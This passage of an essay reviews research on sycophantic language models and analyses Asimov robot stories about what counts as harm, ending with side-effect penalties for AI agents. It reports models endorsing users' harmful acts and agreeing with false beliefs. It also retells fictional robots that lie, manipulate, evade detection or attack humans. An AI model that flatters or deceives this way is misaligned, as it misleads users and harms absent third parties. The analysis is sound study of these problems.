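Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the largest study of the effects on users, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. The Reddit community had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong.

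On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean percentage points, since the charts give differences from a human rate. On the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts. Their praise could be indirect. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

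The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that either took their side or didn't. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to put things right.

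| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure compares people who got flattery with people who got criticism. The effects were smaller in the live chats, which are the more realistic test. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who got criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattery. Participants still rated the flattering replies higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again.

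The experiments had no neutral group because people tended to take neutral replies as approval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Apart from the letters, they measured only what people intended to do, and they didn't follow up to see whether people reconciled. The models included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced, so the rates may not hold for the newest systems.

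With those reservations, the study shows a harm that discussions of white lies tend to miss. Levine's participants weighed the pain of the truth against its value to the listener. But when a model tells someone that they needn't apologise, the person who loses most may be whoever was owed the apology, who isn't in the conversation and can't rate the response poorly.

A second experiment from the spring of 2026 tested whether making a model friendlier makes it less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had the assistants' answers in real conversations rewritten in a warmer style meant to preserve their content. They trained five models on the rewritten answers, then asked the original and warmer models the same factual, medical and conspiracy-related questions.

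The warm versions' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. For example, a user who feels low might ask whether the Earth is flat and say they think it is. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

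The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that got worse on one test, so the training had not simply made them less capable overall. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth, but training on rewritten conversations evidently doesn't cause the errors by itself.

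Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can change what it says. In the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies whose verdict was already fixed, and tone made no significant difference to people's judgements. These findings are compatible, because a friendly manner may do a reader no harm in itself and still be hard to train into a model without making the model more agreeable.

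### Whether a flattering model lies as Herbie does

Herbie is clearly a liar. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the traditional definition of lying, under which people lie when they say something they believe is false, intending to make someone else believe it. Herbie met both conditions when he told Calvin that Ashe loved her, which he did to spare her pain.

It is harder to say that a language model lies to spare feelings. Its training rewards answers that people like, but does not require the model to represent anyone's pain or try to prevent it. Agreeing with people earned approval during training, which is enough to make the model more likely to agree in future.

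Ignorance doesn't fully explain why language models agree with users' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could match with the right poet, then asked for analyses of the poems while naming the wrong poets. The assistants frequently repeated the mistake. Yao and colleagues found that, when a user objected and suggested a different answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The right answer was in some sense available to the model in these cases, which makes it more like Herbie but doesn't establish that it intended to deceive.

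The warm models looked most like Herbie in their response to sadness, because they made more errors when the user seemed most in need of comfort. Ibrahim and colleagues' simpler hypothesis was that, in the human writing models learn from, warm language tends to go with a reluctance to contradict people, so training a model to use warmer language may also make it more reluctant to contradict. If so, the model has picked up a pattern from people who were sparing each other's feelings, without having their purpose.

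Outward behaviour may not be enough to tell these possibilities apart. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A program given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's internal activity separated all three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. So similar flattering answers can come from different processes, though this doesn't show that any of those processes is a motive.

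The word "sycophancy" encourages people to assume a motive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the term historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes human agency and motivation. In that sense Herbie isn't a sycophant either, since he gains nothing from his lies.

To stop telling comforting lies, Herbie needed to be able to weigh one harm against another, whereas a model trained on approval needs a different training signal. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with lies that users later discover and resent, and with some of the bad decisions that flattery leads to. It would not help with deceptions that users never discover, because those users would have no reason to complain.

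It would also do little for the other person in a quarrel. Herbie had no safe answer once Lanning and Bogert questioned him together, but a chatbot usually hears from one side at a time and can tell each person they were right in separate conversations.

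## Harm to pride, reputation and happiness in other stories

Herbie knew which answers would hurt because he could read minds. Several robots in Asimov's later stories can only watch and listen, but they also treat unhappiness or disgrace as harm. In "Galley Slave" (1957), Lanning assures a nervous professor that the First Law protects "the life and well-being of all humans". Well-being covers much more than injury, but Lanning is trying to place a robot with the professor's university, and the professor doesn't ask what the term means. "Galley Slave" appears in Asimov's *The Complete Robot* (1982) along with "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951) and "Mirror Image" (1972), which extend the meaning of harm in other ways.

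### A romance to cure low self-esteem

In "Satisfaction Guaranteed", U.S. Robots wants to put robots in people's homes. An employee, Larry Belmont, lets the company test one on his wife Claire for three weeks while he is away. The robot, Tony, looks like a tall, handsome man, and she is frightened of him. On the second morning he praises the human brain, and she tells him he can have hers. He replies that she must be unhappy to say that, and asks if he can help. She tells him that her husband thinks she has no brain and that he wants a wife more like the elegant Gladys Claffern.

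To help Claire, Tony reads library books on decorating, cosmetics and fashion, cuts her hair, sends her shopping at the company's expense and redecorates the house by night. After Gladys snubs her in a shop, he suggests inviting Gladys and her friends to a party on his last evening. Just before the guests arrive, he takes Claire in his arms and tells her he doesn't want to leave and that there is more in him than a desire to please her. The doorbell rings before he can kiss her. Claire notices somebody has opened the front curtains and realises the guests must have seen everything. The guests take Tony for her lover and envy her.

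Calvin later explains to Bogert that Tony was obeying the First Law. Claire was coming to harm through "her own sense of inadequacy", so he had to act. He pretended to love her because, Calvin says, any woman would be flattered to stir passion in a machine, and he opened the curtains on purpose. Calvin thinks this was clever and sees no risk to the marriage.

By the last evening Claire has the confidence she lacked three weeks earlier, and her husband Larry comes home to find her changed for the better, though the change frightens him a little. But the three weeks were hard on her. Bogert points out that she avoided Tony, screamed when he held her and spent the last night in hysterics. After Tony caught her falling from a ladder, she slept with a chair wedged against her bedroom door. Calvin sees that Claire was also hurt in a way Bogert has missed, because she fell in love with Tony and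 a car took him away before dawn.

The story never shows anyone telling Claire that the romance was an act. If she doesn't know, some of her new confidence rests on a lie. If she finds out, she loses the compliment that Calvin thinks did her so much good. Her guests also believe she is having an affair, which could have ruined a married woman's reputation in 1951.

Calvin overlooks what Tony did to the guests. Tony's plan worked by making them feel outdone, and Gladys was furious and wanted to leave early. If feeling inferior to Gladys had harmed Claire, the reversal presumably harmed Gladys, and the First Law protects both women. Tony had told Claire that he would obey Gladys less willingly because Gladys was unkind. That might excuse him for being slow to fetch her coat, but not for hurting her. He may have judged her envy the smaller harm, though Asimov doesn't say so.

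Calvin says the company must completely rebuild Tony's model, because women can fall in love even though machines can't. She doesn't suggest giving the robots a narrower idea of harm.

### A false confession to save a reputation

In "Galley Slave", sociology professor Simon Ninheimer sues U.S. Robots for $750,000 over Easy, a proofreading robot that his university leases. He says that Easy rewrote parts of his book so that they misrepresented his colleagues' work and made him look incompetent. He testifies that Easy told him the original passages would have harmed the groups of people they described, and that harming Ninheimer was the lesser evil.

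The explanation is a lie, but a plausible one, because a robot with a broad enough idea of harm might act that way. Calvin is certain that Easy could not, because his brain can't handle the abstractions of an advanced textbook well enough to tell that a phrase in it would harm anyone. She concludes that Ninheimer ordered the changes himself and then silenced Easy by telling him that speaking would harm a human being. As she later says to Ninheimer, he had told Easy that the truth would cost Ninheimer his job. Forcing Easy to talk could damage his brain, and Calvin can't persuade him to talk by arguing that his silence harms U.S. Robots, because the First Law does not protect companies.

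The company's lawyer brings Easy into court as a spectator and calls Ninheimer back to the stand. He says that a man of Ninheimer's age could hardly expect to earn more than $150,000 in the rest of his life, a fifth of the damages he seeks. Ninheimer protests that he has lost far more than his pay. He says his career is over and his name will be a joke even after his death, because some people will never believe that a robot wrote those passages.

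Easy had kept quiet to save Ninheimer's job. Now the robot hears of a much greater harm, which he could reduce by convincing people that a robot was responsible. The First Law potential to speak becomes stronger than the potential to stay silent, so he stands up and announces that he inserted the passages. Ninheimer assumes that Easy is about to expose him and gives himself away by shouting that Easy had instructions to keep his mouth shut.

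Calvin tells Ninheimer afterwards that he should have let Easy talk, because the robot was going to take all the blame and deny that Ninheimer had any part in it. Easy's attempt to save Ninheimer from disgrace ended up causing it because Ninheimer expected Easy to save himself at someone else's expense, as a person might. Calvin knew that Easy would do the opposite, and her trap relied on Ninheimer's mistake.

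Easy was anxious to protect Ninheimer's reputation, yet he had helped to ruin it. Calvin's account of Easy's limits suggests why. The robot could not foresee what the altered passages would do to their author, but he could understand the harm when somebody described it to him. This left him open to manipulation. Ninheimer silenced him by describing one harm and then, without meaning to, made him speak by describing a bigger one.

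Easy's view that disgrace is harm is reasonable, since the trial assumes that money can compensate for a damaged reputation. Clarke includes reputation among the things that robots might damage, along with the self-respect of people whom machines replace. Harm to self-respect would be a serious problem for Easy, because he would cause some of it simply by reading proofs. Ninheimer's assistant says that having the robot do this work almost gives him "a feeling of uselessness". Ninheimer himself tells Calvin that he was prepared to sacrifice his reputation to stop robots from taking over scholarship and depriving scholars of the pleasure of shaping their own books. Nobody explains this to Easy, who finds the book pleasant to work on because it is meant to increase human happiness.

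### An old reputation against a young one

In "Mirror Image", the detective Elijah Baley has to settle a dispute about a stolen idea. R. Daneel Olivaw, a humanlike robot, comes to him from a starship on which two mathematicians are accusing each other of the theft. Alfred Barr Humboldt, who is more than 260 years old, is one of the three most eminent mathematicians in the galaxy, and Gennao Sabbat, who is not yet fifty, is the most remarkable new talent in the field. Each says that he had the idea and that the other man praised it, then claimed it as his own. Each has a robot servant who confirms his account, so one of the robots must be lying. The robots are the same model and have both served for twenty-two years.

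A psychic probe could identify the thief, but neither man will submit to one, because being investigated by laymen would damage his prestige. Daneel observes that people may consider the destruction of a reputation worse than murder. But each man's robot tells Baley that its master's reputation matters less than his life. Each also says it would lie to protect its master's reputation if it thought that reputation more important than the other man's. Neither robot can give Baley a general rule for comparing two people's reputations, and both say that such cases must be decided on their merits.

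Baley exploits this by arguing each case in turn. He tells Sabbat's robot, R. Idda, that a young man who had stolen an idea would have time to live it down, while an old man would see centuries of achievement forgotten and have too few years left to make up for it. Idda then says that his own evidence was a lie and that the idea was Humboldt's.

Baley gives Humboldt's robot, R. Preston, the opposite argument. He says that an old man's long record would survive one lapse, whereas a young man would lose centuries in which he might have done great work. Preston begins to answer and freezes mid-sentence.

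Baley reasons that the thief would have had to order his robot to lie, while the innocent man could have let his robot tell the truth. Preston was therefore lying both to obey an order, under the Second Law, and to protect Humboldt, under the First, and he burned out when he tried to abandon the lie. Idda had no such order to overcome and could move from the truth to a lie. Humboldt confesses when the captain confronts him.

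Daneel objects that the freeze could equally mean Preston was struggling to move from the truth to a lie, which would make Sabbat the thief. Baley admits he had already decided Humboldt was the thief before he questioned the robots. He reasoned that a famous old man would be unlikely to consult a beginner, while a young man might well take a brilliant new idea to a mathematician he revered. The freeze was useful chiefly because it was dramatic enough to make Humboldt confess.

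Both of Baley's arguments are plausible, and they rely on the same facts about the men's ages and careers. The old man has more achievements that could be discredited, while the young man has more of his career left to lose. A robot that must prevent the greater harm needs some way to compare these losses. If he has none, anyone who makes a good case for either side can sway him.

Idda's reversal is the more disturbing of the two because he had been telling the truth, and Baley talked him into accusing his innocent master to spare a thief. Baley had even framed the question as how much Humboldt would suffer if he were guilty. Under the First Law, a robot considers the size of a harm regardless of whether the person deserves it.

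### Harm to people who don't exist

"Cal" (1991) applies the First Law to fiction. Fandom's *Cal (book)* describes the story as a separate volume available only to subscribers to an Asimov collection. The story's main character is a robot who serves Mr Northrop, a mystery writer, and wants to become a writer too.

Cal's first attempt at a story is gibberish, according to the plot summary in Writing Atlas' *Cal*. Northrop pays a technician to improve the robot's vocabulary and intelligence, and Cal's next story features a very polite burglar. After another upgrade, Cal writes a better crime story, but Northrop complains that it dwells too much on punishment. He thinks the Three Laws prevent Cal from writing good crime fiction.

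If Northrop is right, the First Law makes a robot reluctant to harm even imaginary people. This is absurd, because the victim in a mystery doesn't exist. A more sensible worry is that a violent story might distress its readers or inspire one of them to violence, but that would be a reason to protect the readers. Northrop's explanation is also convenient for him. Writing Atlas reports that he steers Cal towards satire because he doesn't want the robot writing mysteries too, and in Fandom's summary Cal grows sick of his excuses.

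Cal's satire is about Winthrop, an immaculately dressed man whom a demon frees from some of his social inhibitions. Winthrop breaks off his engagement, loses his job for not shaving and ends up in obscurity, outside New England society. Easy would have called that harm. Whatever kept Cal from writing a good murder evidently didn't stop him from ruining a character's reputation.

The satire is good enough to make Northrop jealous, and he orders the technician to undo the upgrades. The story ends with Cal considering killing Northrop before that happens, even though concern for imaginary victims had supposedly weakened his crime fiction. Cal knows that nobody would suspect a robot, and he doesn't think the laws will stop him, because he wants to be a writer more than anything else.

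### If harm meant only bodily injury

In the three earlier stories, counting a sense of worthlessness or the loss of a career as harm is reasonable, but it gives a robot a reason to deceive people. Tony pretends to be in love, Easy prepares a false confession, and Idda retracts true evidence. None of the robots has the consent of the person most affected. Claire didn't agree to a staged romance, Ninheimer tried to stop Easy from speaking, and Sabbat didn't ask Idda, his own servant, to call him a thief. Baley says that robots don't ordinarily lie but will do so when the Three Laws require it. The more things count as harm, the more often the Laws will require lying. "Cal" fits this pattern less well, because there the broad meaning of harm mainly restricts what the robot can write.

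A First Law limited to bodily injury would avoid many of these deceptions, though its makers would still have to decide how small an injury could count. Claire would probably have been better off under such a law. Tony could have cooked, redecorated and helped her choose clothes because she wanted him to, and he would still have caught her when she fell off the ladder. He would have had no First Law reason to stage a love scene. She might still have become attached to him, since she was already dreading his departure before he embraced her, but he wouldn't have encouraged it by pretending to feel the same.

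The effect of a narrower First Law is less clear in "Galley Slave." Ninheimer could still have ordered Easy to alter the book and keep quiet, but he could not have strengthened that order with the threat to his job. Calvin could probably have got the truth out of Easy without damaging him. But a robot could not testify in that court, and the judge was likely to discount anything the company's own experts told him, so U.S. Robots might have known the truth and still lost the case. The broad meaning of harm helped Ninheimer hide his fraud, but it also made Easy stand up and provoke the outburst that exposed it.

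If damage to a reputation had not counted as harm in "Mirror Image", Idda would have had no First Law reason to accuse Sabbat falsely. Preston might still have lied on Humboldt's orders. The captain could have ordered Preston to tell the truth, but the story doesn't establish whether a captain's order would outweigh a master's. Baley would still have suspected Humboldt, but he couldn't have used an argument about reputations to make Preston freeze.

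The narrower law would also leave people unprotected against some serious wrongs. Ninheimer could have ordered a robot to falsify a rival's book instead of his own, and the robot would have had no reason under the First Law to refuse, even if it fully understood the consequences.

The change would make little difference to Cal. A stabbing in a mystery is a bodily injury, so a robot that worried about fictional victims would still object to it. Cal would need to know that "human being" in the First Law means a real one. Northrop would be no safer, because killing him is forbidden under any definition of harm, and Cal doesn't expect the prohibition to stop him.

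## The weakened First Law in "Little Lost Robot"

In "Little Lost Robot", U.S. Robots removes half of the First Law without changing the meaning of harm. The story takes place at Hyper Base, a cluster of asteroid stations where physicists are developing an interstellar engine. Their work sometimes requires one of them to stand briefly in a field of gamma radiation. According to Major-General Kallner, who runs the project, a moderate field does a person no harm in that time. The same field destroys robots by collapsing their brains.

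Whenever a technician stepped into one of these fields, the nearest robot ran in to drag him out. If the field was very weak, the robot succeeded, and work stopped until somebody had cleared all the robots out. If the field was slightly stronger, the robot collapsed before it reached him, and the base lost an expensive machine.

### The man who might forget

Kallner's staff explained to the robots that a man could safely stay in the field for half an hour. The robots replied that he might forget and stay for an hour. The staff pointed out that the robots were risking their own existence over a remote possibility, and then ordered them to stay out. Neither worked, because the First Law overrides both self-preservation, which is the Third Law, and obedience, which is the Second.

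The staff and the robots agreed about what gamma rays do, but disagreed about whether a man who would almost certainly be fine was coming to harm. The staff thought he wasn't, because he was unlikely to be injured, while the robots counted even the possibility of injury as harm.

The robots had some reason to worry. Kallner mentions that the base has had only two accidents, neither of them fatal. He means this to be reassuring, but it also shows that people there make mistakes. Radiation regulators have long assumed that even a small dose slightly raises the risk of cancer, so a better-informed robot could have objected to the half-hour itself. But the same reasoning applies to almost everything people do, since a man might fall off a ladder or choke on his lunch. These robots lacked the tolerance for risk that Clarke thinks a useful robot needs.

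### What U.S. Robots took out

The government ordered twelve robots of the NS-2, or Nestor, model with a shorter First Law, which reads "No robot may harm a human being." These robots don't have to protect people from outside dangers such as gamma rays. They look exactly like normal Nestors.

The company kept the change secret even from Calvin, its chief psychologist. Many people on Earth opposed robots, and the government's only defence was that the First Law was unbreakable. Bogert tells Calvin that the company had little choice, because the government offered a fortune and threatened anti-robot legislation if the company refused. In return, the government promised to use the modified robots only at Hyper Base and to destroy them when the engine was finished.

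The change went much further than the problem required. Kallner's staff wanted robots to ignore one small, well-understood risk, but the change removed their entire duty to prevent harm, so a Nestor could watch a technician faint in a gamma field and leave him there for a day. A narrower change would have kept the inaction clause and set a level of risk below which it didn't apply. The robots would then have ignored a half-hour exposure and still rescued the man who fainted. But someone would have had to decide how much risk counts as harm, and Asimov doesn't say whether his engineers could build such a threshold into a positronic brain.

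Kallner tells Calvin that he had to change the law or do without robots, but he had other options. He could have had the robots cleared out before each exposure, which would have taken time but destroyed none of them. An alarm or a colleague with a watch might have reassured some of the robots, since they worried that a man might forget the time. Gerald Black, a young physicist at the base, hints at another remedy when he gives a workman the cover story that the visitors from U.S. Robots want to design robots that gamma rays damage less. But tougher robots would have made the interruptions worse, because more of the rescues would have succeeded. At the end of the story, Kallner agrees to manage with normal robots or, if necessary, with none.

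The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Roger MacBride Allen's authorised sequels, which began with *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993), include a faction of "New Law" robots whose First Law, like the one in "Little Lost Robot", lacks the inaction clause.

### The falling weight

The crisis begins when Black, who is behind with his work and in a foul temper, swears at a modified robot called Nestor 10 and tells him to go lose himself. Nestor 10 obeys by hiding among sixty-two normal NS-2 robots on a cargo ship. All sixty-three deny having worked at the base, so one of them is lying.

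Bogert isn't very worried, because a Nestor still can't harm anyone. He challenges Calvin to name one way in which it could. Her answer goes as follows:

1. A robot holds a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it is strong and fast enough to catch the weight before it lands.
2. The robot lets go. Because it can still catch the weight, letting go does not harm the person, and the law permits it.
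3. Gravity, and no longer the robot, is now moving the weight.
4. The robot changes its mind and does nothing. The shortened law doesn't forbid a robot to let harm happen, so it permits this too.
5. The weight hits the person.

Under the full First Law, the argument fails at the fourth step, because the inaction clause requires the robot to catch the weight. The clause therefore makes robots finish what they have safely begun, as well as rescue people from outside dangers. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed or drives a car is harmless only while it keeps doing its job properly. Under the shortened law, it could lift the patient and then let them fall. Bogert calls the falling weight a stretch of the imagination, but it belongs to a large class of cases, and Calvin asks him to calculate the risk for the "whole class of response".

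She assumes, without saying so, that the law applies to each step separately. The robot may let go of the weight because it can still catch it, and may then do nothing because that is only inaction, even though the robot itself dropped the weight.

An obvious repair is to make the law take the robot's plans into account, but this would fix only part of the problem. It would forbid a robot to drop a weight that it already intended to let land on somebody, even if it could catch the weight, because that is simply a way of hitting the person. It would not stop Calvin's robot, which changes its mind after letting go. That robot has no harmful plan when it drops the weight, and it doesn't need to do anything more to cause the harm once it forms one.

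### Whether the robot does harm or allows it

Judging the whole sequence of events looks more promising. In *Killing and Letting Die*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot says a person is the agent of a harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going. A person merely allows a harm if they fail to stop a sequence they didn't start. She thinks this difference can decide whether an action is right. For example, rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide may leave one person to die of another danger, but may not drive over a man trapped on the road.

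By this test, Calvin's robot is the agent of the harm because it started the weight falling. In *Doing and allowing, threats and sequences*, Woollard (2008) gives what she considers the best version of Foot's account, on which someone brings about an outcome if and only if their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. She thinks the account still needs to explain what makes something part of a sequence, but letting go of the weight surely qualifies.

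So if the weight lands, the robot has harmed a human being and broken even the shortened law, but by then it is too late to help the person underneath. When the robot let go, it had good reason to think that nobody would get hurt. To protect the person, the law would have to require the robot to act after letting go, and U.S. Robots has removed that requirement.

Philosophers discuss similar cases as "letting yourself do harm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a woman who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. The question is whether, by staying silent, she would be killing him now or failing to stop her earlier act from killing him.

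The philosopher Jason Hanna's answers, summarised in the encyclopedia, suggest that her silence falls between doing harm and allowing it. Suppose she can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. Normally she should save the five, but it seems that she should warn her victim, which makes her silence worse than merely allowing a death. Now suppose five people are about to drink her poison, and she can warn them only by driving over an unconscious stranger. If staying silent were the same as killing the five, she should kill the stranger to avoid it, yet that seems wrong. *Letting Climate Change* (2021), by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, argues that such cases are best understood as an unusual kind of allowing, in which it also matters that the person created the danger.

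If Unruh is right, the words "No robot may harm a human being" don't clearly require a robot to catch a weight it has dropped. The makers would have to add a clause requiring robots to prevent any harm they have set in motion. The philosopher Ingmar Persson thinks it is self-indulgent for people to be especially concerned about their own misdeeds, since the victims of other people's misdeeds suffer just as much. The staff of Hyper Base wouldn't object to this special concern in robots, because they want robots that ignore dangers they didn't create.

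The new clause would deal with the falling weight but leave other gaps. When Calvin later tests the robots by dropping a weight towards a man in a chair, a beam of force knocks it aside at the last moment. Suppose someone else dropped the weight and a Nestor switched off the beam. Foot classes removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm, so on her view the robot would not have set the harm in motion. Jeff McMahan would disagree, because he counts removing a barrier as merely allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the robot didn't provide the beam. The makers would have to choose between these views before building the robot.

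The clause could also bring back the original problem. Nestor 10 worked with Black on the base's field generators. Asimov doesn't say whether these produced gamma rays, but a robot that switched on a gamma field would itself have endangered anyone standing in it. It would have to decide whether a man who might forget the time was coming to harm, and if it reasoned as the old robots did, it would run in to drag him out.

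### The same problem in the design of AI agents

Researchers have had a similar difficulty stopping AI agents from causing damage as a side effect of their tasks. One approach reduces an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a way to measure those changes by comparing, at each step, the current state of the world with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

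Applying this comparison to the falling weight reproduces Calvin's argument. Just after the release, the weight has barely moved, so the penalty is small. At the next step, the comparison starts with the weight already in the air, so an agent that does nothing matches the standard exactly and receives no penalty.

The paper's solution is to simulate what happens later if the agent takes no further action. If the agent has let go of the weight, the simulated weight hits the person, and if it hasn't, the weight stays in its hand. The agent is therefore penalized for the damage as soon as it lets go. But this also penalizes harmless actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that such a penalty ignores a jumping agent's ability to land. Likewise, a robot would be penalized for tossing a ball over somebody's head even if it was going to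 catch it. The paper suggests simulating what the agent would actually do next. That takes the catch into account, but it also means Calvin's robot isn't penalized for letting go of the weight, because it meant to catch it at that moment.

Judging one step at a time also gives an agent no reason to undo the effects of its earlier actions. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an agent opens a door on its way to the shops, and the wind may blow in and break a vase. The agent should shut the door, but a comparison that starts from the open door doesn't reward it for doing so.

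### Finding one robot among sixty-three

Calvin first interviews all sixty-three robots, which takes five hours and reveals nothing. Bogert analyzes the recordings and finds no differences either. Calvin then tries to tell the robots apart by how they respond to a person in danger.

In the first test, a man sits in a chair while a weight drops towards him ten times and a force beam knocks it aside. Normal robots have to jump forward to save him. Bogert says they do so even after the third or fourth drop, when they must know the man is safe. The shortened law doesn't require Nestor 10 to move, so Bogert hopes the first drop will take him by surprise and he will start late. But all sixty-three robots jump every time, and the timings show nothing unusual. The shortened law doesn't forbid a rescue, and a robot acts as quickly by choice as by compulsion, so Nestor 10 can copy the others perfectly.

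The normal robots' behaviour in this test helps explain why Kallner's staff never won their argument about gamma rays. If a robot jumps to save a man it knows is safe, telling it he is safe will not stop it.

For the second test, Calvin adds electric cables between the robots and the man. She tells the robots that touching the cables would kill them, though a relay will cut the current if a robot steps on one. She expects the First Law to make the normal robots move forward anyway. Nestor 10, who has no duty to rescue the man and no orders to follow, should obey the Third Law and stay in his seat.

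This time none of the robots move, and they all give Calvin much the same reason. They would gladly die to save a master, but a robot that died on the cables would not reach him. He would die anyway, and someone else might come to harm later because the robot was no longer there to help. One of the robots had suggested this the night before, but none of them can remember which.

Calvin had assumed that the First Law requires a robot to attempt a rescue even if it can't succeed. Nestor 10, presumably the robot that spoke up, persuaded the others that it doesn't. He could not make himself walk to his death as a normal robot would, so he gave the others a reason to stay put too. His argument is a good one, because if the man will die whatever the robot does, staying put doesn't allow any harm that the robot could have prevented. The point about future rescues is cleverer, since it makes the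 robot's own survival a way of protecting people.

The same argument might have helped at Hyper Base. In the stronger gamma fields, robots collapsed before they reached the technician, so those rescues were as futile as crossing the cables. According to Kallner, his staff argued that the technician was in no real danger, which the robots wouldn't accept. Nobody seems to have told them that they would never reach him. Telling them this would not have stopped the rescues in very weak fields, where the robots survived, but it might have prevented the destruction of robots in the stronger ones.

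Calvin now needs a difference between the robots that has nothing to do with the First Law, and she finds one in their training. NS-2 robots leave the factory able to detect radiation but not to tell one type from another. The technicians at Hyper Base, however, have taught Nestor 10 to identify wavelengths.

Before the final test, Bogert tells each robot separately that gamma rays will lie between it and a person in danger, and that the rays would destroy its brain at once. He advises it to stay where it is if it detects them. The robots then go to their places without a chance to talk to one another. Calvin sits in the chair herself, and Black fills the space around her with harmless infrared rays.

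When the weight falls, the normal robots detect radiation, assume it is gamma radiation and stay still, following the reasoning Nestor 10 taught them. Nestor 10 recognises the radiation as infrared and knows that nothing prevents a rescue. He expects the others to rush forward and starts to do the same. He takes two steps before he remembers that they can't tell infrared from gamma radiation.

The shortened law would have let Nestor 10 stay in his seat. He gave himself away by imitating the robots with the full law and forgetting how little they knew. Calvin blames his vanity, since he didn't like to remember that humans had taught him what he knew. His extra knowledge changed what he expected the First Law to require of the other robots, whereas Herbie's changed what the law required of Herbie himself.

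### The attack on Calvin

Calvin orders Nestor 10 to come to her. He comes slowly, talking in fragments about his order to stay lost, his intelligence and the disgrace of being found by a weak, slow master. Then he puts an arm on her shoulder and his weight forces her to the ground. Black floods the area with gamma rays and the robot collapses.

Calvin had warned Bogert about a robot that sets up an accident and then stands back from it. Nestor 10 instead uses his own arm, and the shortened law forbids harming someone that way as plainly as the full one does. If he was trying to hurt her, he was breaking the prohibition that remained, which was too weak to stop him, rather than exploiting a gap in the wording.

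Calvin doesn't think the weakened First Law failed completely. She says afterwards that she wasn't attacked exactly, and that what was left of the First Law "was still holding him back". She was not hurt, so by a strict reading the robot may never have broken the law. But Black intervened within seconds, and nobody can know how much longer the law would have restrained the robot.

The order to get lost can't by itself explain the attack. Black gave it as forcefully as he could, but an order comes under the Second Law, which should never outweigh a ban on harming people. According to Calvin, robots resent taking orders from people they consider inferior, and the First Law keeps that resentment in check. Black's insults made Nestor 10 desperate to prove himself, and each test he beat made him worse. In *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, Blum (2016) builds on this to read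 the story as a conflict between master and slave. He argues that the robots' awareness of their place among masters and equals undermines the First Law, and that the missing clause is only one instance of a deeper incompleteness in the rules.

That reading fits what Nestor 10 says as he approaches Calvin, but it probably understates the importance of the missing clause. The company had deleted part of the law's wording and expected the rest to remain almost as effective. Bogert admits early on that the change made the robots' brains less stable, though he considers them safe enough. He later calculates a very small chance of a breakdown under extreme circumstances and tells Calvin that such circumstances are unlikely, but Nestor 10 then encounters them.

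The behavior of the other modified Nestors is evidence that the deletion alone did not cause the trouble. The first of them had been at the base for nine months without incident, and Bogert finds them friendlier than average. Insults and a badly worded order seem to have been necessary too. But nobody in the story swears at a normal robot and tells it to get lost, so it is unclear whether a robot with the full First Law would have remained safe under the same treatment. Most likely, the deletion reduced the margin of safety, and the order and the robot's pride removed the rest. Calvin has the other modified robots destroyed as a precaution.

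Black's rescue of Calvin also settles the argument about gamma rays, at least in practice. He exposed her to them for five seconds and told her not to worry because the dose was too small to harm her, but one of the base's original robots would have tried to drag her out.

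## Weighing one harm against another

When Black turns the gamma rays on Calvin, he accepts a tiny risk to her to stop a bigger one. Robbie makes the same kind of choice when he knocks the breath out of the little girl, Gloria, to save her from the tractor. Her father and the factory's overseers react too slowly to help, and the tractor crosses her path half a second after Robbie grabs her.

If the First Law is an absolute ban on harm, it forbids both of Robbie's options. Grabbing Gloria hurt her, and leaving her alone would have let the tractor hit her. Herbie broke down when every option caused harm, but Robbie doesn't hesitate. He evidently compares the two harms and picks the smaller. The comparison is easy because both harms are bodily, both would happen to Gloria, and both are nearly certain. Robbie can tell that being crushed is worse than being winded without knowing how much worse.

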